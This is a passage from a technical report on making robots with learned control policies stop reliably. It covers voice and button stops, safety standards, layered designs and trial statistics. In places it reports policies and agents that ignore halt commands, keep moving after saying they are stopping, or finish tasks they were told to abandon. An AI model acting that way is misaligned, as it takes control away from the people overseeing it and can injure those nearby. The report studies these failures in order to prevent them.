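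The same device cuts the power if no radio message arrives for 300 milliseconds, so a broken link stops the robot. A voice stop needs something similar, because a dead microphone produces the same silence as a user who isn't speaking. The detector could send the controller a regular signal while it is working, and the controller could hold the arm still if the signal stops. To test the microphone, the robot could occasionally play a short tone and confirm that the detector picks it up.

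Even a person with a hand on the button needs time to see that something is wrong. *Somatic Safety* (2025) includes a transcript of a test in which a robot arm moves next to a resting dancer while an operator watches with her hand over a red button. The arm suddenly turns towards the dancer's legs. The operator presses the button about two seconds later, when the arm is already close to the dancer's thigh.

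A stop button works only for someone who can reach and press it, so a wheelchair user might want a voice stop. The voice stop should supplement the button, and whether it could ever replace the button is partly a legal question.

### Missed stops and false stops

Every detector has a threshold, and lowering it trades missed stops for false ones. Suppose that p is the probability that somebody wants the robot to stop, C_miss is the cost of ignoring them and C_false is the cost of stopping for nothing. Halting is the better choice whenever

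p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed stop is 100 times as bad as a false one, the robot should halt as soon as the probability exceeds 1%.

Some designers set the threshold much higher. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes an arm that accepts the Korean words for "start" and "stop" only if the recogniser's confidence is above 0.9. If that score were a true probability, this threshold would make sense for "stop" only if a false stop were nine times as bad as a missed one. A strict threshold is right for "start", but the threshold for "stop" should be far lower.

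False stops may annoy an owner into switching the detector off, though. When Eirale and colleagues tested their keyword detector on recordings about a second long, it missed 6 of 195 keywords and reacted wrongly to 4 of 10,810 other recordings. At that rate, a detector that checked one recording a second would cause a false stop about every 45 minutes of continuous speech. Most people could tolerate that, but a lower threshold would make false stops more frequent.

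Stopping for every suspicious movement takes more time. In the simulated kitchens, the tripwires fired about ten times per minute of robot time. If each one triggered a 4.3-second agent turn, a real robot would stand still for about 44 seconds for every minute it worked. Handling simple cases without the agent, such as a hand that has been gone for two seconds, could avoid much of this delay.

A pause can also make a robot fail its task. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) tested policies that remember earlier images. On one task, a pause of 100 steps reduced one policy's successes from 50 of 50 episodes to 7. When the researchers kept images of the pause out of its memory, it succeeded in all 50 again. On another task, where the pause came while the robot was carrying a cube, the policy succeeded in only 31 of 50 episodes even with this fix. So a policy with memory can lose track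 of where it is in a task, and repeating the instruction may not be enough to restart it.

The software can't determine at first whether a stop was false, so the robot should respond to every stop in the same way. It should hold its position, keep its grip, say that it has stopped and wait. To end the hold, a person should have to press a button or say a distinctive phrase such as "carry on with the task". There is no hurry while the robot is stopped, so the software can use slow, accurate transcription. Before the robot moves again, the software should take new images and hide the pause from any policy that has a memory.

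A missed stop is harder to handle, because the robot can't tell that it missed a command. The person will probably repeat the word more loudly, and shouted speech is harder to recognise. Using two thresholds would partly help. A sound that might have been "stop" would slow the arm to half speed and make the detector more sensitive for the next few seconds, and a clearer one would halt the arm. At half speed, the arm travels half as far during the delay and needs a quarter of the braking distance. If the second attempt also fails, somebody has to press the button. The developers should keep the recording and use it to retest the detector.

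## Emergency stops and the standards for robots that work beside people

An emergency stop button works even when the policy ignores every command, because it acts on the motors and brakes through a circuit that the policy can't influence. The standards for industrial robots require such a stop, and a spoken "stop" almost certainly doesn't meet their definition of one. But those standards don't cover home robots or robots that assist disabled people, and a button may be hardest to reach in those settings. Speech and learned programs can still stop a robot earlier or more gently than a button would, as long as they can't block or delay the other stops.

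### From the button to the brakes

The international standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). It divides the equipment into input, processing and output. On a typical robot arm, these parts work as follows:

1. A small current flows through closed contacts in the button whenever the robot is free to move. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart, even if they have stuck together, and a latch holds the button down.
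2. A safety relay, separate from the computer that runs the policy, detects that the current has stopped.
3. The relay cuts the power that turns the motors.
4. Springs close the brakes on the joints. The brakes need current to stay open, so they close when it stops.

A cut cable has the same effect as pressing the button, because it also interrupts the current. The policy can't prevent the stop, since a motor without power can't carry out any command. Some robots use a safety controller instead of a relay. The controller runs software, but its program is short and fixed, engineers test it separately, and retraining the policy doesn't change it.

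Many robots have an emergency stop with two sets of contacts and two circuits, so that a single fault can't disable it. A performance level, or PL, is a grade from a to e for how reliably a safety function must work. At PL c, the estimated rate of dangerous failures is below three per million hours, and at PL d it is below one. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a manufacturer of stop buttons, gives PL c as the minimum for an emergency stop. According to Leuze, a maker of safety sensors, one circuit may be enough for PL c.

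ISO also requires the stop to override all other functions in every operating mode and to last until a person resets it by hand. The reset must not start the machine, but the spoken "OKAY" on Sangchai and colleagues' arm both resets the stop and restarts the arm. IDEC also quotes a rule that the machine's instructions must require users to find out why somebody pressed the button before they release it.

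A person should be able to press the emergency stop button without weighing the consequences, so designers have to consider them in advance. ISO 13850 requires that the stop create no additional hazards. For example, if a robot is holding a steel plate with an electromagnet, the magnet may need to stay on while everything else loses power.

### Cutting the power or keeping it on

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories.

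| Stop category | What happens | Permitted as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once and the brakes stop the arm | Yes |
| 1 | The drives slow the arm under control, then the motors lose power | Yes |
| 2 | The drives slow the arm under control and the power stays on | No |

ISO 13850 leaves the choice between categories 0 and 1 to a risk assessment. Category 0 relies on the fewest parts, but the arm can leave its planned path as it brakes, and gravity pulls it down until the brakes close. If the brakes took a tenth of a second to close, an arm in free fall would drop about 5 cm (½ · 9.8 · 0.1² m), though friction in the gears makes the real drop smaller. Category 1 largely avoids these problems but relies on the drives to slow the arm correctly, so engineers usually add a timer that cuts the power after a set time, whether or not the arm has stopped.

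A category 2 stop is useful for ordinary pauses, but Control Design's *E-stop devices can take many forms* warns against using it in dangerous situations. The software holds described in earlier sections resemble category 2 stops because the motors stay powered and keep the arm in place. These holds therefore couldn't serve as emergency stops even if they worked every time.

A powered hold can still be part of a safe design if something checks that the robot is not moving. The European Union's Machinery Regulation calls this an operational stop and requires the machine to monitor and maintain it. A program that commands zero motion doesn't meet that requirement by itself. A controller can accept an idle command while the robot keeps moving, as happened when the two simulated humanoids carried their load half a metre too far.

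### The stops that an industrial robot must have

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, *Robotics*, which ISO revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the task and the surrounding equipment.

The 2011 edition required PL d for safety functions in general, while the new edition sets a default level for each function. The table is based on IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by Matthias Umbreit, who is active in ISO's robotics committee.

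| Safety function | What triggers it | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person, by hand | All hazardous machine functions end | PL c |
| Protective stop | A safeguard, such as a scanner or a switch on a gate | The hazardous functions that the safeguard controls end | PL d |
| Enabling function | A person releases a hand-held switch or squeezes it fully | Protective stop | PL d |
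| Reduced speed | A mode that limits the robot's speed | The robot moves no faster than 250 mm/s | PL d |

The emergency stop probably has the lowest level because it is a backup. A protective stop may have to work every time somebody walks up to the robot, perhaps hundreds of times a day, and that person may be relying on it without paying attention. An emergency stop matters only after something else has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. ISO 13850 forbids designers from using it as a substitute for other safeguards.

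Designers can depart from the default levels after a more detailed risk assessment. Umbreit describes the Part 2 annex that lists these levels as informative, whereas KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, which Otto Görnemann wrote about the final drafts, describes it as binding. KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation.

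The new edition also requires a normal stop, for uses such as ending a shift. It should bring the robot to rest safely, without accidentally releasing its load. Umbreit adds that the normal stop should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Someone who tells a robot to stop because it has picked up the wrong box usually wants something closer to a normal stop than an emergency stop.

The enabling function is especially useful to people who test learned policies. The operator holds a switch with three positions, and the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle one. The operator can stop the robot without finding a button or speaking, either by letting go or by clenching the hand, which people often do when startled.

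According to Görnemann, any portable device that can start a hazardous motion, including a phone or tablet, needs both an emergency stop and an enabling switch. This rule would probably cover a phone app that turned spoken instructions into movements of an industrial robot, though it would not cover a tablet that only displayed the robot's status.

The limit of 250 mm/s shortens the distance the arm travels during any kind of stop. The safety function enforces the limit whatever the policy outputs, which matters because a policy can output a large movement at any time.

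Part 1 also introduces a class for very weak robots, whose safety functions usually need only PL b. In the final draft, this class covered arms with a moving mass up to 10 kg, a force up to 50 newtons and a speed up to 250 mm/s. Many light arms could meet these limits, but only if something reliably prevents the policy from exceeding them.

### Working without a fence

Robots that share their space with people need something other than a fence. ISO used to cover these in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, and has now moved most of its requirements into Part 2 of ISO 10218. There are three methods:

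- **Hand guiding:** a person moves the arm directly with a hand-operated control.
- **Speed and separation monitoring:** sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch people, but only within limits on force and pressure that should prevent injury.

For speed and separation monitoring, the required distance has to cover everything that happens until the robot stands still. In simplified form it is

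S = v_h · (t_r + t_s) + v_r · t_r + b + m

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the time the sensors and controller take to react, t_s is the braking time, b is the braking distance, and m is a margin for measurement errors and outstretched arms.

Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. If the robot moves at 250 mm/s and brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 0.25 seconds and about 3 cm to stop. The required separation S is then about 0.62 m plus the margin if the reaction time is 0.1 seconds, and about 1.36 m plus the margin if it is 0.5 seconds, which is roughly the longest delay of the tripwires on the real arm. With that longer delay, the fixed limit of 0.6 m in Chen, Zong and colleagues' kitchen tests would be far too short for somebody walking briskly.

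The program that detects the person must also be reliable enough for a protective stop, which by default means performance level d (PL d). A few hundred test runs can't show that a vision-language model meets that level. TRIP could still stop the robot for dangers that a scanner can't recognise, such as a person reaching for the same mug as the robot, while a certified scanner enforces the minimum distance.

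Power and force limiting has a different weakness, which is that the same force can be harmless when the robot holds a sponge and cause a serious cut when it holds a knife. Umbreit distinguishes contact that clamps a part of the body from contact that only pushes it away. Force limits usually matter for large, blunt surfaces, and pressure limits for sharp edges on tools or workpieces.

ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the tool, the object and the task as well as the arm, so only a particular application can count as collaborative. This is a problem for general-purpose policies. An engineer can assess an arm that always packs the same soft packages. But if users can ask it to pick up anything in the room, the engineer has to assess every object within reach or keep the dangerous ones away from the arm.

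### Whether a spoken "stop" can count

Saying "stop" is a single human action, as ISO 13850 requires of an emergency stop. But a microphone does not fit ISO's definition of an emergency stop device as a "manually actuated control device", because it has no part that a person operates by hand.

The standard's definitions and general requirements don't mention speech, so they don't explicitly ban it. Descriptions of the permitted devices don't mention it either. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists palm-operated buttons, wires, ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals, and Control Design also mentions paddle buttons. Since foot pedals are allowed, "manually" doesn't literally mean by hand, but somebody has to push or pull every device on these lists. A spoken command therefore almost certainly can't serve as the required emergency stop, although a manufacturer may add a spoken stop command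 alongside it.

ISO began a periodic review of the standard in October 2025, so the definition could change. Even if it does, a voice stop would have trouble meeting the requirement to be available at all times, since noise or distance can make it fail when the equipment is working properly. A voice stop also works only for people who know a word that the detector recognises, whereas emergency stop buttons are red, on a yellow background where practicable, and should carry no text, so that people recognise them whatever language they read.

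The Machinery Regulation sets similar conditions for control devices in general. These devices must be clearly visible, and people must be able to operate them "without hesitation or loss of time and without ambiguity". Speech is often ambiguous, and *Making Sense of Stop* found this even for the word "stop".

The same regulation does call for some robots to respond to speech. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to respond to people appropriately, and the regulation gives spoken words and gestures as examples. This requirement is in the section on ergonomics, separate from the rules on stopping, so it supports voice control in addition to the emergency stop button, not in place of it.

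Under another rule, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once somebody has given a stop command. This rule could matter more for policies that ignore commands. It doesn't specify the form of the command, so a robot might well violate it if the manufacturer advertised that the robot stops when told to, but the policy kept it moving after the recogniser had detected the word.

### The robots that the industrial standard leaves out

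ISO 10218 applies to workplaces, such as factories, warehouses and laboratories, that are closed to the public and where the people near the robot are working adults. Both parts of the standard exclude household products, service robots that the public can approach, medical robots and aids for people with physical impairments.

Many of the robots in earlier sections would therefore fall outside the standard if someone sold them for their intended use, including the wheelchair-mounted arm in *VoiceGuard* and household robots that run π0.5. The standard also doesn't cover the driving hazards of an arm on a mobile base. A manufacturer can still use its methods, but some of its assumptions don't hold in a home. Children and visitors have no training, nobody locks the door to the robot's workspace, and the person who needs help most may be unable to reach a stop button.

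Other ISO projects cover parts of this gap. ISO 13482, published in 2014, applies to personal care robots, including mobile servants and robots that carry people. It predates today's learned policies by about a decade. In 2025 ISO was drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, such as humanoids, which may fall if they lose power. In 2024 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on using AI in safety functions. It offers guidance but sets no requirements that a manufacturer could certify a product against.

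### What European law will require

European law reaches further than ISO 10218, because it covers machinery in general. It exempts many electrical household appliances, however, and manufacturers of home robots will have to work out whether that exemption applies to them. The rules are also changing:

- On 7 September 2026, the European Union listed the new ISO 10218 under the existing Machinery Directive. Manufacturers who follow the standard can now presume that they meet the directive's requirements that it covers.
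- On 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation replaces that directive, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains.
- By 2 August 2028, further rules on high-risk AI in machinery must apply.

The last date comes from the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which moves the main requirements for AI in machinery out of the AI Act and into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write those requirements. Until it does, the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply in full.

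Some of those requirements directly concern stopping. No object the machine is holding may fall or fly off, which covers the bottle that one of Liu and colleagues' policies dropped. An emergency stop must end the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. A humanoid could, for example, crouch before its motors lose power. The law doesn't require an emergency stop if one wouldn't reduce the risk, but a manufacturer would have to explain why no version of it helps.

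Additional rules require autonomous mobile machines either to stay in an enclosed area or to carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles. Where relevant, a remote supervisor must be able to stop the machine or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not operate while that function is inactive. A supervisor may therefore need a way to move a delivery robot off a road, since stopping it there could be more dangerous.

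For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the control system must keep them within their "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct them at all times. It is unclear how this applies to a general-purpose policy. An engineer can define a movement space by setting fixed limits on the joints, but a policy meant to do whatever the user says has no clearly defined task.

Under the regulation, according to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour. The same applies to machinery with such a system built in, unless the system has its own approval. A VLA that moves the arm isn't necessarily a safety component, but a learned program that the manufacturer relies on to stop the arm would be one. It is less clear whether the program's behaviour counts as self-evolving if the network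 never changes after sale.

Industry groups had asked for more time in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), warning that people might interpret and apply some of the requirements differently. Görnemann noted that the final drafts of ISO 10218 did not support some of the new legal requirements, including those on self-developing AI in safety functions. So a manufacturer that keeps learned software out of its safety functions has a much clearer route to approval.

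### The case for keeping stops outside anything learned

Many safety engineers would go further and keep every stop separate from learned software, whatever the law allows. Their best argument is that a stop should not share the faults of the system it has to stop. If a policy mistakes a hand for a bowl, it will reach for the hand, and the same mistake will keep it from stopping. A separate circuit could also fail, but for different reasons, so the two are unlikely to fail together.

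An engineer can also list the ways a switch, a relay or a brake can fail and design the circuit so that most failures stop the robot. Nobody can make such a list for a network with billions of parameters. Its response to a stop command may depend on the lighting, the wording or the position of the arm, and every round of training can change it. The takeover tests showed that a good result from the start of a task can be misleading.

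This principle is older than learned policies. The Association for Advancing Automation's *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy* describes an earlier robot standard that required the devices limiting an arm's movement to work "outside" the robot's program. Engineers didn't trust ordinary programs to limit an arm's movement, even though they could read all the code.

### The case against relying on a button

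Someone who says "not that one" wants the robot to put one object down and pick up another, but a button can only stop the robot, and after an emergency stop they must also restart it. If an emergency stop is the only way to intervene, people may tolerate small mistakes until one becomes dangerous. They may also use it for trivial reasons, a misuse that the normal stop should reduce.

Buttons can be out of reach as well. IDEC quotes a recommended height of 0.6 to 1.7 m above the floor for hand-operated devices, which suits a standing worker but not someone who has fallen or whose arm the robot has pinned. More buttons, cords and pedals can help. A wireless button can too, but ISO 13850 then requires at least one stop device permanently available on the machine. For people who can't operate any of these, a voice stop that usually works is much better than none.

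A third objection is that cutting the power may make the robot drop its load. This is a weaker argument for learned stopping, because engineers can usually solve the problem mechanically. A spring can keep a gripper closed without power, and ISO 13850 already allows magnets to stay on. Görnemann reports that the new robot standard also covers arms that might sink when the power fails, and requires a safety function to check that they hold their position where safety depends on it.

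Judgement becomes more important when holding still is harmful. A robot supporting a patient can't just let go when it stops, but one that has clamped a hand should release it. A fixed design can still help a lot. ISO 10218 covers moving the arm without drive power, which can help rescuers free somebody, and ISO 13850 forbids emergency stops from interfering with functions that release trapped people. But no fixed response suits both the patient and the clamped hand, so the robot or a person has to recognise which situation it is.

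The two sides disagree mainly about whether a learned program may be the only protection against a serious injury. The case for separate stops doesn't rule out a learned policy that understands "Not that one," which is a request for different work. The published results don't support relying on a learned program alone to protect anyone who has an alternative. For a user who can only speak, it is better to make a missed command less harmful by limiting the arm's speed and force and keeping dangerous objects out of its reach.

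### Combining them

A sensible design uses learned software for requests that need interpretation, with a simpler protective layer beneath it. Either layer can stop the robot, but the learned software cannot cancel a stop.

| Part of the design | Responds to | Response | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and planner | "Not that one", "put it back" | Changes the task | Yes |
| Halt program | "Stop!", or a danger in the camera image | Holds the arm and keeps the grip, with the power on | Partly |
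| Protective stop | A scanner, gate or enabling switch | Stops the robot at PL d | No |
| Emergency stop | A button, cord or pedal | Stops the robot, cuts the power and latches | No |
| Fixed limits | Nothing, since they are always active | Restrict speed, force and space | No |

Suppose a robot in a laboratory reaches for the wrong flask. The operator says "not that one", and the policy does not respond. The operator then shouts "stop", and the halt program holds the arm. If the program does not detect the word and the operator steps closer, the scanner stops the robot. If the arm still keeps moving, the operator can press the button. Throughout, the fixed limits keep the arm slow enough to allow these steps.

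The protections aren't fully independent. The halt program and a protective stop may use the same drives to slow the arm, and the spoken command and the button both rely on the operator noticing the mistake. Adding another speech recogniser would therefore help less than adding a scanner.

More stops also mean more interruptions, and some robots can't stop safely at every moment. The halt program should therefore normally leave the power on, so that a false alarm delays an arm by a few seconds and lets a humanoid finish its step. Cutting the power is better left to the protective and emergency stops, after the robot has moved to a stable position if it needs to.

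The design also has to control how the robot restarts. A VLA may keep sending movement commands while the motors have no power. If the controller accepted them as soon as somebody released the button, the arm could jump. By law, releasing an emergency stop may allow a restart but must not cause one. The software should discard everything the policy produced during the stop, and the drives should accept new commands only after a person has deliberately restarted the robot.

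## Testing whether a robot obeys

A developer who has given a robot a halt program, a scanner and a stop button still has to find out how often each works. Trials can show that a spoken "stop" fails less than once in 50 attempts, but they can't realistically show that a safety function fails less than once in a million hours. To establish a rate that low, engineers have to rely on parts simple enough to check by calculation.

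### What to measure

Most robot tests report how often the robot completes its task, which is a poor measure of obedience. *DERAIL* notes that a low score on its "remain still" tests doesn't mean the robot stayed still. It may have done a different task or dropped the bowl.

Robots can also score well on task completion while acting unsafely. *SafeStage* (2026) checks robots before they move an object, while they carry it and after they put it down. In 23.9% of all runs, the robot completed the task but broke a safety requirement. Adding a general safety reminder to the instruction helped only slightly, and specific safety instructions made the results worse overall. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), 15 policies completed more than 90% of tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe, for example because the robot pressed too hard or disturbed objects nearby.

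Measuring only whether the robot stays still is also inadequate, because an unplugged robot would pass every time. Ordinary task scores can also reward doing nothing. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) reports that the software recorded a success in five of 200 simulated scenes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The researchers excluded those scenes and checked every remaining success on video.

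A test of obedience therefore needs several measures:

| Question | Measure | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot start without a task? | Non-start rate | It completes or touches something, or moves 5 cm or more |
| Does it stop when told to? | Path length and displacement after the command | It moves more than a set tolerance |
| Does it finish a task it should abandon? | Completion after takeover | It completes the task at any time before the recording ends |
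| Does stopping cause an accident? | Physical incidents | Something drops, tips over or collides |
| How long does it take? | Time from the end of the word to the last movement | It takes longer than the safety distance allows for |
| Does it stop for no reason? | False stops per hour | It halts although nobody asked it to |

For a halt command, the test also needs an exact rule for what counts as stopping. Let t₀ be the end of the spoken word, T the longest acceptable delay, H the time for which the arm must then stay put, and ε the movement allowed. With p_t for the gripper's position at time t, the robot passes if

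‖p_t − p_{t₀+T}‖ ≤ ε for every t from t₀ + T to t₀ + T + H

If the tolerance ε is 1 cm, a gripper that strays by 4 mm passes with 6 mm to spare. *SafeVLA-Bench* writes its safety rules in a similar form and also records this margin, so a developer can see how close the robot came to failing. Because learned policies drift while holding still, the hold time H should be at least as long as the robot might have to wait for a person.

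The recording also has to continue after the task is over. In their safe-stopping tests, Liu and colleagues ended the wine-bottle runs as soon as the robot succeeded but let the stove runs continue for the full 300 steps, so only the stove runs could have shown an accident after the robot succeeded.

A robot that halts a fifth of a second after hearing "stop" may already have spent five seconds doing the wrong thing, so the time a person takes to say the word needs a separate measurement. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people watched a robot with artificial eyes and said "stop" when they noticed a mistake. With two versions of the eyes, they took 4.7 and 5.5 seconds on average, and the slowest took 12.7 seconds. The clock started before the robot's arm moved, so these times include a period when people had less evidence to judge from. They are still far longer than the 0.86 seconds people needed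 in the test with the microphone ring, where they were waiting for a signal.

### Matched runs and changing conditions

A halt command can seem to work because the robot was about to pause anyway. To rule this out, a developer can save the state of a simulated robot in the middle of a task and restart from it four times, changing only what happens next:

1. Nobody speaks, and the robot should finish the task.
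2. Somebody makes an ordinary remark, and the robot should carry on.
3. Somebody says "stop", and the robot should halt.
4. A script holds the arm, which shows how still it can be and whether holding is safe.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) uses a similar control with software agents. While an agent was checking a server, the researchers sent it a halt message after its first or second command. They also ran the task without the message and confirmed that the agent would otherwise finish. They counted the commands the agent ran after the halt message and recorded separately whether it acknowledged the message. Tests of talking robots need the same distinction, because a robot can say it is stopping and keep moving.

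Matched runs also simplify the statistics. Jang and colleagues compared two conditions by counting only the starting states in which the outcome differed. When they told one of their retrained checkpoints to "do something", its outcome differed from the ordinary checkpoint's in two of 200 states, both times towards staying still. If the training had no effect, two changes would go in the same direction half the time, so this result isn't meaningful evidence of an effect. With another retrained checkpoint, the outcome changed in 175 states, always towards staying still, which chance can't explain.

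Developers need to repeat the whole test on every new checkpoint, because three training runs that differed only in their random seed gave non-start rates of 1–57%, 25–81% and 87.5–100%. A developer who picks the best of many saved checkpoints should pick it using starting states that are not in the final test. Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints using ten states per task and tested them on 40 others.

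At least six conditions should vary:

- Wording and language: "stop", "wait" and "no, not that one", including phrases that were not in the training data, and sentences such as "stop at the wall" that don't call for an immediate halt.
- Speaker and noise: different ages, accents and speech impairments, as well as whispers, shouts and running motors.
- Moment in the task: the approach, the last centimetres before a grasp, carrying and letting go. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) triggers stops at random moments when training a humanoid, and a test could do the same.
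- Object in the hand: nothing, something heavy, something slippery and an open cup.
- Speed: up to the fastest the robot can move.
- Scene: rooms and objects that were not in the training data.

Ten wordings, ten speakers, five moments, four objects, three speeds and ten scenes make 60,000 combinations. The developer can draw the conditions for each trial at random, in roughly the proportions expected in use, instead of testing every combination. The measured failure rate is then an average over that mixture, which may hide a high failure rate under one condition. If one trial in 20 involves a frightened shout, 200 trials include only about ten shouts. Conditions that are rare in daily use but likely in an emergency need a separate set of trials.

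Existing safety benchmarks leave much of this work to the developer. *VLA-Risk* has 3,784 episodes with impossible instructions or misleading labels in the scene, but none of its six kinds of alteration is a command to stop. *SafeVLA-Bench* scores recordings of ordinary tasks.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a stop command fails with probability p each time. The chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the trials are independent. The largest p that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is

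p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that it is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The humanoid VITA-E stopped in all 30 trials that Liu and colleagues reported, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 9.5%. For *VoiceGuard*, with 20 successful stops, the rate could be as high as 13.9%. Both systems may fail much less often than that, but 20 or 30 trials are too few to show it.

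A test with failures needs more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) proposes approving a policy only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below a target chosen in advance. If the policy fails k of n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time. The next table gives the number of trials needed.

| Target failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
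|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The developer has to fix the number of trials beforehand unless the statistical method allows early stopping, because adding trials until the result looks good makes the bound too optimistic. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that one early-stopping method reduced the trials needed to compare two policies by up to 70%. Such a method would not help much here, because it can only shorten tests that the system is going to fail. A system that fails once in 1,000 commands has more than a 5% chance of getting through any run shorter than 2,995 trials without a failure, so no valid test can end in approval before then.

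It is harder to make trials independent than to run many of them. *Physical AI* points out that trials may resemble each other because they share an operator or a setup. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried, however many runs they did. The same applies to voices. If ten people each say "stop" 50 times and the robot always halts, the upper bound on the failure rate for those ten people is 0.6%. But the share of all people whose "stop" the robot regularly misses could still be as high as 26%, because the test included only ten people.

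*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also describes how one robotics team, TRI LBM, tests policies. For every combination of task, policy and condition, the team makes 50 runs on real robots and 200 in simulation, and the evaluators don't know which policy they are watching. This is careful by the field's standards, but even 50 runs without a failure leave a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate.

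### What simulated trials are worth

Running thousands of trials is practical in simulation, but the results may not carry over to a real robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies on nine tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The researchers ranked the policies in each simulator and measured how well that ranking correlated with the ranking on real robots, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.40 for the simulator SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. A little extra training on data from REALM raised its correlation to 0.88.

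The results behind these averages vary widely. VLA-Arena ranked the policies exactly as the real runs did when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when they changed how the scene looked. The figures are also rough, because there were only five policies and five real runs for each combination. *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026) found a similar spread. In one comparison, real success rates correlated at 0.85 with those in the paper's own simulator and at −0.27 with those in SIMPLER.

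Simulation is much better at exposing failures than at ruling them out, and a simulated failure rate is a poor estimate of the real one even if the simulator ranks policies correctly. The LIBERO checkpoints that ignored "remain still" ran in the simulator they were trained in, with perfect transcription and no background noise. A real kitchen is unlikely to make them reliable. In Li and colleagues' tests, π0.5 followed negated instructions somewhat more often on a real arm than in simulation, but it still failed in nearly nine trials out of ten. A policy that fails in simulation should therefore be changed before it is tried on a real robot, and passing in simulation does not remove the need for real trials.

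*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to combine a few real runs with many simulated ones. One way is to run the same situations on the real robot and in the simulator, then correct the simulated average by the average difference. This works best for common failures. If 50 real runs contain no failure, the real failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and more simulated runs can't lower that bound unless the developer already knows how closely the simulator matches reality.

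A developer can test some parts of a stop without a simulator or a policy. Sending the arm a halt signal at full speed lets the developer measure its braking distance. If each recorded command takes ten seconds, a loudspeaker can play 3,000 of them in one night to test the recogniser. Testing the recogniser and the brakes separately also shows which one to repair. If the recogniser misses 1% of commands and the halt program fails on 1%, up to 2% of commands will fail to stop the robot.

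The rate of false stops needs to be measured per hour of listening. If the robot listens to ordinary conversation for 30 hours without halting, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 3/30 per hour, or one false stop every ten hours.

### From failures per command to failures per hour

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, also assigns performance levels based on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, as IDEC explains. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ therefore takes about 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure.

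| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free testing needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 hours (3.4 years) |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |

A thousand robots could complete the three million hours for PL d in about four months, but only if they all ran the same software throughout. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes this point about self-driving cars, where every software update restarts the count. Developers of learned policies release new checkpoints far too often to keep the same software running for four months.

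Multiplying a failure rate per command by the number of commands per hour gives a failure rate per hour. If people tell a robot to stop once an hour and the command fails 1.5% of the time, the highest rate still compatible with 200 clean trials, that makes 0.015 failures per hour, which is 150 times the upper limit for PL a. The comparison is loose, because the standard's failure rates mainly describe parts that break, such as a relay whose contacts stick. A recogniser that mishears a shout isn't broken, although the robot still fails to stop.

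Giving a robot stop commands one after another is faster than waiting for them to come up in normal use. If a robot is normally told to stop once an hour, a failure rate below one in a million hours means fewer than one failure in a million commands, which takes three million trials to show. At one trial a minute, a single robot would need 5.7 years instead of 340. This faster testing misses faults that build up slowly, such as worn brakes or software that slows down after weeks of running.

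A performance level also requires more than a low failure rate. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the 2023 edition of ISO 13849, covers further requirements, including those on software and on single causes that disable several parts at once.

### Evidence that doesn't come from trials

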